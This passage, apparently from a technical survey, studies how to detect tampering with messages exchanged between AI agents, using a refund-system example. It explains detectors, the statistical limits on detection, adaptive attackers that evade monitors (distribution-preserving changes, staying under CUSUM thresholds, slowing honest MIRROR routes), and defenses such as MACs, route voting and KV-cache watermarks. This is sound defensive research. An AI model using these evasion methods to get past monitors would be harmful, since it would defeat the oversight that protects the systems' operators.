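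The model learned from 8,000 normal traces with about 40,000 events, recorded over 12 hours. It found 92.3 percent of omitted events. An earlier version, which only checked whether the number of events was unusually low, found 71 percent. Many agents have legitimate bursts and lulls, so a missing event often leaves the count within its normal range.

Pathak and Jain set the alarm threshold at the 5th percentile of the normal traces, so about 5 percent of normal sequences would also trigger it. They attribute the missed omissions mainly to retries and fallbacks that did not occur during the 12 hours of recording. A longer recording might therefore help.

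### Normality scores in continuous control

Some software agents exchange no text. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do a task together, such as carrying a load, and their actions are numbers, such as the force of a motor. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) had such agents watch each other's actions to detect an attacker who replaces the actions of one agent.

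Each agent has a neural network that predicts what its neighbor will do next. The prediction is a normal distribution with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the d numbers in an action vary and how they vary together. When the neighbor takes the action a, the agent computes a normality score:

z = −½ (a − μ)ᵀ Σ<sup>−1</sup> (a − μ)

The score is 0 if the neighbor takes exactly the action the network predicted as most likely, and falls as the action moves away from that. If the predicted distribution is right, the expression without the factor −½ follows a chi-square distribution with mean d and variance 2d. The score therefore has mean −d/2 and variance d/2, whatever the agents are doing. This lets the detector use one threshold in very different situations.

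A single odd action means little, so the detector accumulates evidence with a method called CUSUM. After each step it updates a running total:

c<sub>new</sub> = max(0, c<sub>old</sub> + (m − z)/σ − w)

Here m and σ are the expected mean and standard deviation of the score, and w is a small allowance that pulls the total back toward zero. In one test, d was 4 and w was 0.5, so m was −2 and σ was about 1.41. While a neighbor behaves normally, the total falls by 0.5 per step on average until it is near 0, then stays there. If an attack pushes the average score to −4, the total grows by about 0.9 per step and passes a threshold of 10 after about 11 steps. A second total, with the signs of m and z swapped, detects an agent whose actions are suspiciously close to the prediction.

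Kazari and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked run a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal run. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The AUC was between 0.993 and 0.999 in four simulated tasks against the most damaging attack, but it was sometimes much lower, down to 0.58, against attacks that did little damage.

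An AUC near 1 does not guarantee few false alarms. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 could still catch no attacks at any threshold that flags fewer than 1 percent of normal runs, and those are the thresholds that matter when attacks are rare.

### False alarms per real alarm

The next table applies the measured rates to a system in which one item in 10,000 is malicious. Depending on the detector, an item is a message, a response, a sequence of events or a neighboring vehicle. The rates for the three detectors in the A-Trust experiments are averages over all tasks and arrangements under the Agent-in-the-Middle attack.

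| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53% | 4.3% | about 810 |
| Language-model judge | 62% | 7.2% | about 1,200 |
| A-Trust | 84% | 7.6% | about 910 |
| AcMAS | 92–95% | 4–7% | 420 to 760 |
| Hidden Markov model | 92.3% | about 5%, from its threshold | about 540 |
| MADE, largest changes | 94.7% | 5.5% | about 580 |

The rows come from different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. But at the thresholds tested, none of them would be practical as the only check on a busy system where tampering is rare. Perplexity gives fewer false alarms per real alarm than A-Trust, even though it misses almost half of the altered messages. A-Trust might still be the better detector if both had the same false-positive rate, but we can't tell from these averages.

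A shop can live with more false alarms if each one takes little effort to handle. For example, it could hold a flagged refund for an hour and ask the review agent to confirm it through another connection, which would take less work than having a person investigate.

### Attackers that adapt

The false-positive rate depends only on P and the threshold, so the shop can measure it and rely on the result until its normal messages change. The detection rate also depends on Q, which the attacker can change after learning how the detector works. For example, suppose a test flags only approvals above $500. If the relay stops producing them, the detection rate falls from 40 percent to zero, but the shop still gets false alarms on 2 percent of its untouched messages.

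A detection rate measured against a fixed attack depends on the attack as much as on the detector. The attacker in Lun and colleagues' experiments made the same kind of change throughout and did not adjust to the judge. The near-zero attack success is therefore little evidence of how the judge would perform against an attacker who first tests messages on a similar judge.

Kazari and colleagues tested an attacker that adapts to the detector. It had access to the normality scores, and its training penalized it for letting the team succeed and for moving the scores away from their normal mean. In a task where a row of pistons moves a ball, the team's reward was 228.6 without an attack and 83.1 under the fixed attack, which the detector recognized with an AUC of 0.999. One adaptive attack did 91 percent as much damage as the fixed attack and lowered the AUC to 0.907. A stealthier one lowered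 it to 0.876 but did only 61 percent as much damage.

In that task, the attacker had to give up some of its effect to stay hidden, but this isn't always so. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) tested an earlier version of the detector on a task in which five agents gather food together. Against the fixed attack, the detector's AUC was 0.979. An adaptive attack did just as much damage, but the detector caught it only about 20 percent of the time.

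Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The agents may see too little of each other's surroundings to predict each other well, or the task may need such precise cooperation that a small change ruins it. The refund system resembles the second case, because changing one word is enough to get claim 4417 paid.

Some of the other detectors have had weaker tests of this kind or none. Zhao and colleagues let several malicious vehicles coordinate their changes so that each could do less on its own. With three such vehicles, the accuracy of object recognition was 44.0 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for a defender who knew which vehicles were malicious. Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on AcMAS as an open problem. When agents work in rounds, AcMAS keeps updating its average from the agents it has just judged normal:

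μ<sub>new</sub> = 0.7 μ<sub>old</sub> + 0.3 × (average of the agents judged normal)

This helps the detector follow legitimate changes. But a compromised agent that stays just below the threshold also enters the average and can slowly pull the average in its own direction. The attacker would have to keep this up over many rounds without triggering an alarm, which Xu and colleagues consider difficult.

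### Detection without the sender's cooperation

The payments endpoint can run a detector on any message it can read. The review agent doesn't need a key, an extra message field or any information about the detector. This is useful when the messages come from another company whose software the shop can't change, or from an LLM provider that doesn't sign its responses.

A detector can also flag a sender that someone has taken over. Three of the four attacks in the A-Trust experiments and all of those in the AcMAS experiments worked through compromised agents. If those agents had signed their messages, every signature would have been valid.

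Suppose the review agent normally approves 61 percent of claims, and an intruder makes it approve 75 percent. No single approval would look unusual, but a CUSUM total of the verdicts would keep growing. With an allowance of 0.1 and a threshold of 50, the CUSUM detector would raise an alarm after about 270 messages, or roughly 40 minutes at the shop's usual pace. If the verdicts are independent of each other, it would raise a false alarm only about once per million messages.

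The detector works only if the shop measured the normal approval rate before the takeover. If the agent was already approving claims for friends when the shop collected its data, the detector would treat those approvals as normal. An intruder who adds only one fraudulent approval a week would also be hard to detect, because the approval rate would barely change.

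## Tampering that leaves the statistics of the messages unchanged

Suppose the review agent approves half of all claims and denies the other half, with each verdict independent of the others, and a relay reverses every verdict. The shop now makes the wrong payment decision on every claim, but the payments agent still receives equal numbers of approvals and denials in random order, so a detector that reads only the verdicts cannot detect the tampering.

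Tampering is distribution-preserving if everything the detector observes has the same probability distribution with the tampering as without it. Whether a change qualifies therefore depends on what the detector observes. Suppose a relay passes on verdicts for 10,000 claims a day, each equally likely to be an approval or a denial, and it copies the first verdict of each day onto all of that day's claims. Each message is still an approval half the time, so a detector that checks messages one at a time can't detect the change, but one that checks the whole sequence raises an alarm because all 10,000 verdicts are identical.

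Reversing every verdict evades both of these detectors, but a detector that also takes the claims as input would catch it, because the approved claims are now the ones with the wrong receipts.

### A limit on every test

Let P be the distribution of what the detector observes without tampering, and Q the distribution with tampering. An observation can be a single message, a day of messages, or messages together with their claims. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event.

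**Theorem.** A test with false-positive rate α has a detection rate of at most α + TV(P, Q). If P = Q, its detection rate is exactly α.

To prove this, let A be the set of observations that the test flags. Then α = P(A), and the detection rate is D = Q(A). D − α = Q(A) − P(A) is the difference between two probabilities of the same event, so it is at most TV(P, Q), and it is zero if P = Q. If the test also makes random choices, A can depend on their outcome, but the inequality holds for each A and therefore on average.

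In the earlier example with five kinds of refund message, approvals above $100 made up 11 percent of untouched messages and 80 percent of altered ones. No other event separates the two distributions better, so the total variation distance is the difference between these two shares, 0.69. The best test reaches the limit at a false-positive rate of 11 percent, where it catches 80 percent of altered messages. At 2 percent it catches only 40 percent, below the limit of 71 percent.

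The theorem applies to both a simple threshold and a language-model judge. A more capable judge may get closer to the limit, but it can't exceed it with the same data. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses two related facts about KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Processing the data never increases the divergence, and observing something additional never reduces it. An organization that suspects distribution-preserving tampering should therefore give its detector additional data before paying for a better model.

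### How much the relay can change

If the review agent approves 80 percent of claims, reversing every verdict would cut the approval rate to 20 percent. To keep the rate at 80 percent, a relay must turn as many approvals into denials as it turns denials into approvals. Only 20 percent of the verdicts are denials, so it can alter at most 20 percent of all verdicts in each direction, or 40 percent in total. It does this by reversing every denial and a random quarter of the approvals. If the original verdicts were independent, the new ones are too, so a detector that analyzes the whole sequence can't detect the tampering either.

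If a share p of the verdicts are approvals, the relay can alter at most a share 2 × min(p, 1 − p) of all verdicts without changing the share of approvals.

Suppose verdicts are again evenly split, but the detector also has access to the claims. A simple rule, such as whether the receipt names the right product, predicts the verdict correctly for 90 percent of approvals and 90 percent of denials. If the relay reverses every verdict, agreement with the rule drops from 90 percent to 10 percent. A detector that raises an alarm whenever at least three of five verdicts differ from the rule's predictions would flag 0.9 percent of untouched groups of five and 99.1 percent of reversed ones.

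A more careful relay can keep the verdicts' agreement with the rule at 90 percent by grouping the claims by the rule's prediction. Within each group, 10 percent of the verdicts go against the rule. The relay reverses all of these and one in nine of the others, which alters 20 percent of all verdicts.

| What the detector sees | Most verdicts the relay can alter without changing the distribution |
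|---|---|
| Verdicts, 50% approvals | 100% |
| Verdicts, 61% approvals | 78% |
| Verdicts, 80% approvals | 40% |
| Verdicts, 50% approvals, and a rule that predicts 90% of them | 20% |
| Verdicts, 50% approvals, and a rule that predicts 99% of them | 2% |

The extra context helps a lot, but the remaining 20 percent includes every claim on which the review agent disagreed with the simple rule, and those are the claims where the shop most needs the agent's judgement.

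Preserving the joint distribution of verdicts and amounts also limits what the relay can gain, because the shop still pays out the same total on average. To get $900 for an accomplice, the relay has to take about $900 in refunds away from other customers.

### Small differences add up

Most attackers would rather change the distribution a little than keep it exactly the same. To measure how quickly a small change becomes visible, statisticians use the KL divergence:

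KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(m) log( Q(m) / P(m) )

The sum runs over all messages m, and the logarithm is natural. Pinsker's inequality connects this quantity with the limit on detection:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(Q‖P) / 2 )

KL divergence is useful here because it simply adds up over independent messages. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its messages, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum. For n independent messages with the same two distributions, the divergence is n times as large, and therefore

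TV ≤ √( n · KL / 2 ).

Suppose the KL divergence is 0.0002 per message. Over 100 messages it adds up to 0.02, and the square root of half that is 0.1. A test that flags 1 percent of untouched sequences of this length can then catch at most 11 percent of the altered ones.

Raising the review agent's approval rate from 61 to 62 percent gives the relay a divergence of about 0.0002. At 10,000 messages a day, that is 100 wrongly approved claims, worth $8,000 at $80 each. Over a whole day, the bound from Pinsker's inequality reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e<sup>−KL</sup>), is better for such large divergences, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out.

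The next table uses whichever of the two inequalities gives the lower limit. The last column estimates how well the best test would perform if both approval rates were known, assuming the accumulated evidence is normally distributed.

| Messages observed | Limit on detection at a 1% false-positive rate | Approximate detection by the best test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 4.5% |
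| 10,000 (one day) | 94% | 37% |
| 100,000 (ten days) | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

The relay's theft would probably go undetected for a day but not for ten. To stay hidden for longer, the relay has to alter a smaller share of the messages. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) studies a similar problem, in which a sender tries to keep an observer from noticing that it is transmitting. The sender can use about √n unusual symbols among n symbols before the observer can distinguish the transmission from noise.

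In the refund system, a relay can keep the total variation distance below 0.1 while adding about 10 approvals if it stops after one day, or about 98 if it continues for 100 days. The longer attack adds only about one approval a day on average, but it would still cost the shop almost $8,000.

The square-root limit applies only if the altered messages have a different distribution from the untouched ones. If the distributions are equal, the KL divergence is zero for any number of messages, so a longer record does not help the detector.

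### Stealthy attacks on control systems

Control engineers have studied this kind of attack in detail, because a controller often knows the state of a machine only through sensor messages that someone may have altered. Khazraei and colleagues define two levels of stealth:

- An attack is **strictly stealthy** if no detector, at any time, has a detection rate above its false-positive rate.
- An attack is **ε-stealthy** if no detector, at any time, has a detection rate more than ε above its false-positive rate.

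An attack is strictly stealthy exactly when the KL divergence between everything observed with and without the attack is zero. It is ε-stealthy if the total divergence never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)). For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01, which 50 messages reach at 0.0002 each. By Pinsker's inequality, 100 such messages would still meet the same ε, so the first limit is sufficient but stricter than necessary when ε is small. Both limits apply to the whole attack, so a relay that keeps the approval rate at 62 percent will eventually exceed them.

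*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) also uses the term ε-stealthiness and calculates the most damage that an ε-stealthy attacker can do. Papers in this line of work limit how fast evidence accumulates. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack ε-stealthy if, among detectors that keep catching at least a fixed share of attacks, none has a false-positive rate that falls faster than about e<sup>−εk</sup> after k observations. With ε = 0.0002, a detector's false-positive rate could still fall to about two in a billion after 100,000 observations. Khazraei and colleagues therefore consider this a weaker form of stealth, since a detector that runs for long enough may eventually succeed.

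Liu and colleagues also describe an attack that closely resembles the reversed verdicts. A sensor measures a changing quantity and sends a remote estimator the difference between each measurement and its predicted value, which the estimator uses to correct its estimate. Without an attack, these differences are independent and normally distributed around zero, so a difference of +2 is as likely as −2. An attacker that reverses every sign leaves the distribution unchanged but pushes each correction in the wrong direction. For a single measured quantity, Liu and colleagues prove that no other strictly stealthy attack of the linear type they study does more damage.

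The damage can be large. Let A be the share of its value that the quantity keeps from one step to the next, P the normal mean squared prediction error, K the weight that the estimator gives to each difference, and σ² the variance of the differences. The attack multiplies the mean squared prediction error by

1 + 4A²K²σ² / ((1 − A²)P).

If A is 0.9 and the process and the sensor each add noise with a variance of 1, the error becomes about 11 times as large, but no detector that uses only the differences can do better than guessing.

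Khazraei and colleagues show that such an attack can also make a system unsafe. Their example is a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. The attacker shifts the camera images slightly so that the car appears off-center, and the controller steers to correct it. As the real car drifts, the attacker enlarges the shift so that the images show the car near the center of the lane. The attack is harder to detect when the initial shift is smaller and the attacker's estimate of the car's real position is more accurate.

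A better controller can make this attack harder to detect. The controller reacts to the false position in the images, and a good one quickly brings that position back to normal, which removes the evidence of the initial shift.

### Why a tag still exposes the change

A tag check still detects when the relay reverses a verdict, because the payments endpoint uses the key to check the message. The relay can perfectly imitate the distribution of messages and tags, but it can't compute the correct tag for the altered message without the key.

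Laur's lecture notes *Message Authentication* (2009) give an example small enough to check by hand. The endpoints choose one of four keys at random, and each message gets the tag a or b.

| Key | Tag for DENY | Tag for APPROVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a | b |
| 3 | b | a |
| 4 | b | b |

Anyone without the key sees that half of all approvals have the tag a and half have the tag b. A relay that inserts approvals with random tags reproduces this distribution exactly, so no detector without the key can distinguish them from genuine ones. The payments endpoint has the key. If the key is 2, the endpoint rejects every approval with the tag a, so it catches half of the forged approvals and accepts all the genuine ones. The relay does no better if it first reads the tag a on a genuine denial, because that leaves keys 1 and 2, which give an approval different tags.

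Ueli Maurer generalized this idea. Maurer (2000), in *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing*, treats the receiver as a statistical test that has to decide between two explanations for what it received. Let X be the message with its tag, and K the key. In the simplest case, the two explanations are:

- **The sender made X.** The message and the key have the joint distribution P(x, k), in which the tag depends on the key.
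- **An attacker made X without having seen any genuine message.** X is independent of K. If the attacker imitates genuine messages perfectly, the joint distribution is P(x) · P(k).

The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second is the mutual information I(X;K), the information, in bits, that a genuine message contains about the key. If this were zero, the distributions would be equal and even a receiver with the key could only guess whether a message was genuine.

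A receiver that never rejects a genuine message has to accept every pair (x, k) for which P(x, k) is above zero. The imitating attacker's chance of success is therefore the sum, over those pairs, of

P(x) · P(k) = P(x, k) · [ P(x)P(k) / P(x, k) ].

This sum is the average of the ratio in square brackets over genuine messages. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a positive quantity is at least 2 raised to the average of its base-2 logarithm. The average logarithm of this ratio is −I(X;K), so

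P(forgery) ≥ 2<sup>−I(X;K)</sup>.

Simmons proved this limit on impersonation, but the derivation uses only a comparison of two distributions. In the example with four keys, a message contains one bit of information about the key, and the forger succeeds half the time.

The theorem about keyless detectors also applies to tag checks. For the earlier code, with tag a·m + b modulo 1,009, the total variation distance between the two joint distributions is 1 − 1/1,009. The receiver has a false-positive rate of zero and catches 1,008 of every 1,009 forgeries, which is the most the theorem allows. Without the key, the distance between the forged and genuine messages would be zero.

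The inequality gives a limit on how good a scheme can be, not a guarantee that a particular scheme is good.

Authenticating more messages with the same key also weakens its protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Maurer (1999) states in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography* that if the endpoints authenticate n messages with one key, an optimal attacker succeeds with probability at least 2<sup>−H(K)/(n+1)</sup>, where H(K) is the entropy of the key. For a 256-bit key, this lower bound is 2<sup>−128</sup> after one message and 2<sup>−32</sup> after seven.

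### Context that the relay cannot copy

A secret key is the most reliable thing that an attacker can't reproduce, but partial knowledge of a random event can sometimes serve instead. Maurer (1997), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion*, considers a sender, a receiver and an attacker who each know something different about the same random event. If the attacker can use what it knows to produce a message that relates to the receiver's information exactly as the sender's message would, the receiver can't tell the two messages apart. Maurer calls this situation simulatable. Otherwise, the sender and receiver can use what they know about the event to authenticate messages, provided that the event repeats often enough.

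In one of Maurer's examples, a satellite broadcasts random bits, which everyone receives with some errors. The review agent attaches its copy of the first 1,000 bits to send APPROVE, or of the next 1,000 to send DENY. The payments agent compares the attached bits with its own copy.

Suppose the review agent and the payments agent each receive 10 percent of the bits incorrectly, and the relay receives 20 percent incorrectly. The two agents' copies differ in about 180 of 1,000 bits. To turn a denial into an approval, the relay has to attach its own copy of the first 1,000 bits, which differs from the payments agent's copy in about 260. If the payments agent accepts up to 220 differences, it rejects about one genuine verdict in 2,000 and accepts about one forgery in 500. The agents can use these bits only once. If the relay received the bits as accurately as the review agent, it could imitate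 the review agent perfectly, and the check would not detect the forgery.

*Keyless Authentication and Authenticated Capacity* (Tu and Lai, 2021) proposes a related method that needs no shared key. It uses the noise on the connection between sender and receiver, which produces a signal at the receiver that is hard for an attacker to replicate over its own noisy connection. Like the noisy-channel scheme of Lai and colleagues, it doesn't help against a gateway.

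How much a detector in the refund system gains from seeing the claims also depends on whether the relay can see them. If it can, it can choose its changes so that the verdicts still fit the claims, as in the case where it altered 20 percent of the verdicts. But if the review agent and the detector can both read the warehouse's record of returned goods and the relay can't, the relay can't determine which reversed verdicts would contradict the record, so contradictions accumulate. Unlike a key, though, the record isn't random, so a relay that has information about the customers may be able to guess much of it.

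### Attackers with an imperfect model of normal messages

A real attacker doesn't know P, the distribution of genuine messages, exactly, so its errors leave some statistical evidence. If a relay estimates k independent numbers, such as the shares of different kinds of message, from m observed messages and then imitates them for n messages, the total KL divergence is about kn/(2m) on average. The tampering can therefore still be hard to detect statistically when m is much larger than kn.

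Suppose the relay records 300,000 refund messages, about a month's worth, and then sends 10,000 imitations. If it has to estimate only the approval rate, the divergence is about 0.017 and the total variation distance is at most about 0.09. If it has to estimate 1,000 numbers, the divergence is about 17, and a detector that had both exact distributions would catch the relay almost every time.

But the shop has to estimate P too, often from the same messages that the relay has seen, and it doesn't know Q. It can't recognize an imitation whose errors are smaller than those in its own estimate. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about power grids, where historical data can help both operators and attackers build statistical models. In the attacks it describes, several attackers in different places can each add random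 errors to one measurement without communicating.

An attacker may not need an explicit model. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that chooses its next action by running many simulations of the target system. It maximizes the expected damage minus λ times the KL divergence, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated vehicle navigation and cruise control. When a language model writes the messages, the relay can have the same model rewrite the text around an altered tool call, and Luo and colleagues argue that statistical checks on the text then detect nothing unusual.

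The relay can make some changes without estimating P. It can reverse evenly split verdicts without knowing anything else about the messages. It can also swap the verdicts on two claims, which leaves the daily number of approvals unchanged. Research on hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones has reached a similar result. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) uses a KL divergence to measure how well a message is hidden, and presents a universal method that works without knowledge of the distribution of ordinary messages.

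The objection is strongest when the attacker has seen few genuine messages, keeps tampering for a long time, or has to write new text in the style of a model it can't use. It is weak when the attacker can reuse genuine messages or the detector reduces each message to a few numbers.

### Harm that the detector cannot see

Another objection is that a harmful message must differ from a harmless one somewhere, so a sufficiently good detector should be able to find the difference. This is correct if the harm depends only on what the detector observes. Suppose the harm from an observation lies between 0 and H. Tampering can then raise the average harm by at most

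H · TV(P, Q).

For example, if every refund is worth $80 and the relay changes the approval rate by one percentage point, the total variation distance for one verdict is 0.01, so the shop's average payment rises by at most $0.80 per message. If the relay doesn't change the distribution, the average payment stays the same.

The objection also holds for messages that are harmful in themselves. If the review agent never writes install commands, a relay that adds one changes the distribution of messages, and a detector that examines the whole message can find the added command.

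But the harm may depend on something the detector doesn't see. An approval of $80 is harmless if the customer returned the product and harmful if they didn't. The message can be identical in both cases, even though the product is back in the warehouse in only one of them. In the lane-keeping example, the images show a car near the center of the lane while the real car is leaving the lane.

Such harm may become visible later, when customers whose refunds the relay denied complain and the shop finds that many had valid claims. The detector can then use the complaints as new context, but the shop has already paid the wrong customers.

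## Checks by several routes and by hidden keyed marks

The shop can also protect itself by not relying on a single relay. In MIRROR, a scheme by Lun and colleagues, the review endpoint sends each verdict over several routes, and the payments endpoint accepts the version that most routes deliver. Neither endpoint needs a key or a model of normal messages. Other schemes use a key to hide a pattern in the message itself instead of attaching a tag, and the receiver tests for the pattern statistically.

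### A vote among routes

MIRROR uses an odd number of routes, k = 2t + 1. With t = 2, there are five routes, and a verdict travels as follows.

1. The review agent's model writes the verdict once. The program around it canonicalizes the message, including a sequence number and the time, and computes its SHA-256 hash.
2. The program sends the full message with its hash over t + 1 = 3 routes, and only the hash over the other two.
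3. The payments endpoint waits for a limited time and counts the hashes that arrive.
4. If more than half of all k routes delivered the same hash, the endpoint takes the message from a route whose copy matches it. Otherwise it rejects the message.

On a single route, a hash without a key doesn't protect against tampering by the relay, which can alter the message and recompute the hash. When the message travels over several routes and the receiver accepts the majority version, a relay that controls only a minority of them can't get an altered message accepted by recomputing the hash. If two of five gateways deliver an approval for claim 4417 with a correct hash, the other three still deliver the hash of the denial, and the payments endpoint accepts the denial.

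**Theorem.** Suppose both endpoints are honest, all honest routes deliver identical bytes, and nobody can find a second message with the same hash as a given one. If the attacker controls c < k/2 routes, the payments endpoint accepts an altered message only with negligible probability.

This holds because more than half of the routes deliver the genuine hash, so no other hash can win the vote. To get a different message accepted, the attacker would have to deliver one with the same hash, which the assumption rules out. The payments endpoint can also recover the genuine message, because t + 1 routes carry a full copy and the attacker controls at most t routes.

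Ordinary outages use up the same margin as attacks. If the attacker controls c of the k routes and f others fail, the genuine message is sure to get through only if c + f < k/2. If two of five routes are hostile and one is down, neither the genuine verdict nor the false one reaches three votes, so the payments endpoint accepts neither.

Lun and colleagues tested five routes on programming tasks in AutoGen. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two routes, and always succeeded with three or more. As they point out, this follows from the voting rule, so the test mainly confirms that the program implements the rule correctly. All five routes led to one shared backend, so the experiment did not test the assumption that routes fail independently. MIRROR needs no extra model calls, but Lun and colleagues did not measure the delay it adds.

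### Routes that share a provider

The theorem holds only if the attacker controls providers that together carry fewer than half the routes. If the shop splits five routes 2-2-1 among three providers, it can withstand an attacker who controls any one provider, but not one who controls any two.

Suppose each provider has a 2 percent chance of tampering with messages, independently of the others. This is close to the rate of 9 in 428 that Liu, Shou and colleagues found among LLM routers.

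| Arrangement | Hostile providers it survives | Chance that the attacker wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 0 | 2% |
| Five routes, one provider | 0 | 2% |
| Five routes split 2-2-1 among three providers | 1 | 0.12% |
| Five routes, five providers | 2 | 0.008% |

The last two figures are too low if the providers share something the shop doesn't know about, such as a cloud from which two of them rent servers. Lun and colleagues think the most important open problem is whether real deployments can offer routes that fail independently.

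A signature detects tampering even if the attacker controls every route, and Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever the infrastructure exists. They designed MIRROR for organizations that find it too hard to distribute and replace keys across independent agent systems. They also worry that agents may leak keys, but this is less of a problem if the key stays in the program around the model.

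An attacker could exploit MIRROR's rule for retiring routes. MIRROR replaces routes that disagree with the majority, and it counts a route that delivers nothing in time as disagreeing. An attacker could therefore slow down an honest route until MIRROR replaces it, and gain a majority without breaking into any more routes. Lun and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Agreement among participants who may lie

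MIRROR assumes that the sender and receiver are honest, and the task is harder if they may not be. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this case in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem. One participant sends an order to the others, who then tell each other what they received. All honest participants must settle on the same order, and if the sender is honest, it must be the sender's order.

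Suppose an orchestrator tells two payments agents, A and B, whether to pay a claim. A receives "pay", but B reports receiving "don't pay". A can't tell whether the orchestrator sent conflicting orders or B is lying, so three participants can't reliably agree on an order if one of them is dishonest.

A third payments agent solves the problem. Each payments agent gets three reports, one directly from the orchestrator and one from each of the other two payments agents, and follows the majority. If one of the payments agents is the traitor, each honest one still has two correct reports. If the orchestrator is the traitor, the payments agents all honestly pass on what they received, so they see the same three reports and make the same choice. In general, tolerating f traitors with unsigned messages requires more than 3f participants.

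With signatures, B can no longer invent an order. To claim that the orchestrator sent "don't pay", B has to show that order signed by the orchestrator. If B does, A knows that the orchestrator signed two contradictory orders, and both agents can fall back on a rule such as not paying. Honest participants can then agree however many traitors there are, provided that messages arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, agreement requires that fewer than a third of the participants be traitors, even with signatures. MIRROR can tolerate almost half of its routes being hostile because it has the easier task of getting one message from an honest sender to one receiver.

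### Codes that detect some changes without a key

Some codes can detect tampering on a single route without a key, but only against an attacker with limited abilities. Broadbent, Kapshikar and Rochette (2025), in *Towards Universal Quantum Tamper Detection*, define a tamper-detection code as one whose decoder always recovers an untouched message and almost always rejects a message that the attacker has changed in any of a given set of ways.

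Algebraic manipulation detection codes, for example, protect against an attacker who can add to the stored numbers but can't read them. Let m be a message below 1,009, with 80 for a denial of $80 and 580 for an approval, as before. The encoder picks a random number x and stores

(m, x, x³ + m·x), with the last number reduced modulo 1,009.

If x = 7, the denial becomes (80, 7, 903). An attacker who adds 500 to the first number also has to add 500x to the third, which is 473 modulo 1,009, but it doesn't know x. Changing x as well doesn't help much, because the change then succeeds only if the original x satisfies a quadratic equation, and at most 2 of the 1,009 possible values do.

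A relay can read x, so it can replace the whole message with (580, 7, 367). No code without a key can prevent this, because the review agent could have sent the same encoded message for a genuine approval.

As Broadbent and colleagues explain, Jafargholi and Wichs proved in 2015 that codes exist that can detect very large families of changes, provided that each change alters almost every possible input and doesn't come close to replacing them all with the same value. The proof doesn't provide an efficient code in general. Such codes are better suited to a memory chip that an attacker can disturb but not read than to a gateway.

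### Fragile and robust marks

A keyed mark, or watermark, is a hidden pattern that only a key holder can test for. A fragile mark disappears when someone changes the message, so a receiver that expects the mark can treat its absence as a sign of tampering. A robust mark survives editing, so finding one can show where a text or log came from but not that it is unaltered.

By this definition, a MAC tag is as fragile as possible, since changing a single bit of the message invalidates it. A hidden mark is worth its extra complexity only if the message has no room for a tag, someone is likely to remove the tag, or the evidence has to survive legitimate changes.

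### Marks in a model's internal state

Agents that use the same model can exchange its internal state instead of text. For every token the model reads, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, called a key (unrelated to secret keys) and a value. These lists form the KV cache, and an agent that receives it can continue where the sender stopped. A person can't read the cache, so altered numbers are hard to notice.

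In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) describe a mark for such caches. They tested it on four agents that pass their caches along a chain.

1. The sending program uses its secret key to choose 16 of the 128 numbers in each list. For each chosen number it also derives a random-looking sign, +1 or −1, which differs from token to token and between the model's eight parallel heads.
2. It adds α times the sign to each chosen number. The strength α is 0.3 for keys and between 0.003 and 0.15 for values, depending on the layer.
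3. The verifier has the same secret key. It multiplies each chosen number by its sign and averages over the eight heads. The model's own numbers largely cancel out, but the mark leaves α every time.
4. The verifier measures how closely the results match a constant, averages this over all layers, and accepts the cache if the score is above 0.01.

If the model's own numbers in a layer have a standard deviation of s around zero, the score for that layer is about

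α / √(α² + s²/8).

In one of the later layers, α is 0.15 and s is about 1.09. The formula gives 0.36, and Beheshti and Xu measured 0.37.

With the right key, the score averaged 0.307 over 1,500 handoffs and never fell below 0.291, while no wrong key scored above 0.007. The mark did little harm to the messages, since the agents solved 92.4 percent of mathematics problems with it and 92.0 percent without it. On three other benchmarks, accuracy changed by −2.0 to +1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

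The test is therefore good at recognizing the sender, but the next table shows that it is poor at detecting tampering.

| Change to the cache | Score | Problems solved | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% | Yes |
| Harmless rounding to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% | Yes |
| Shift learned from attacked examples | 0.302 | 1.4% | Yes |
| Moderate noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% | Yes |
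| Strong noise in keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% | Yes |

Beheshti and Xu call the mark fragile and argue that any change strong enough to affect reasoning also disrupts it. They report 100 percent detection under all these attacks, but this means that the test still found the mark in every attacked cache, so their rule would accept them all. Raising the threshold would not help, because the learned shift ruins the answers yet leaves a higher score than harmless rounding does.

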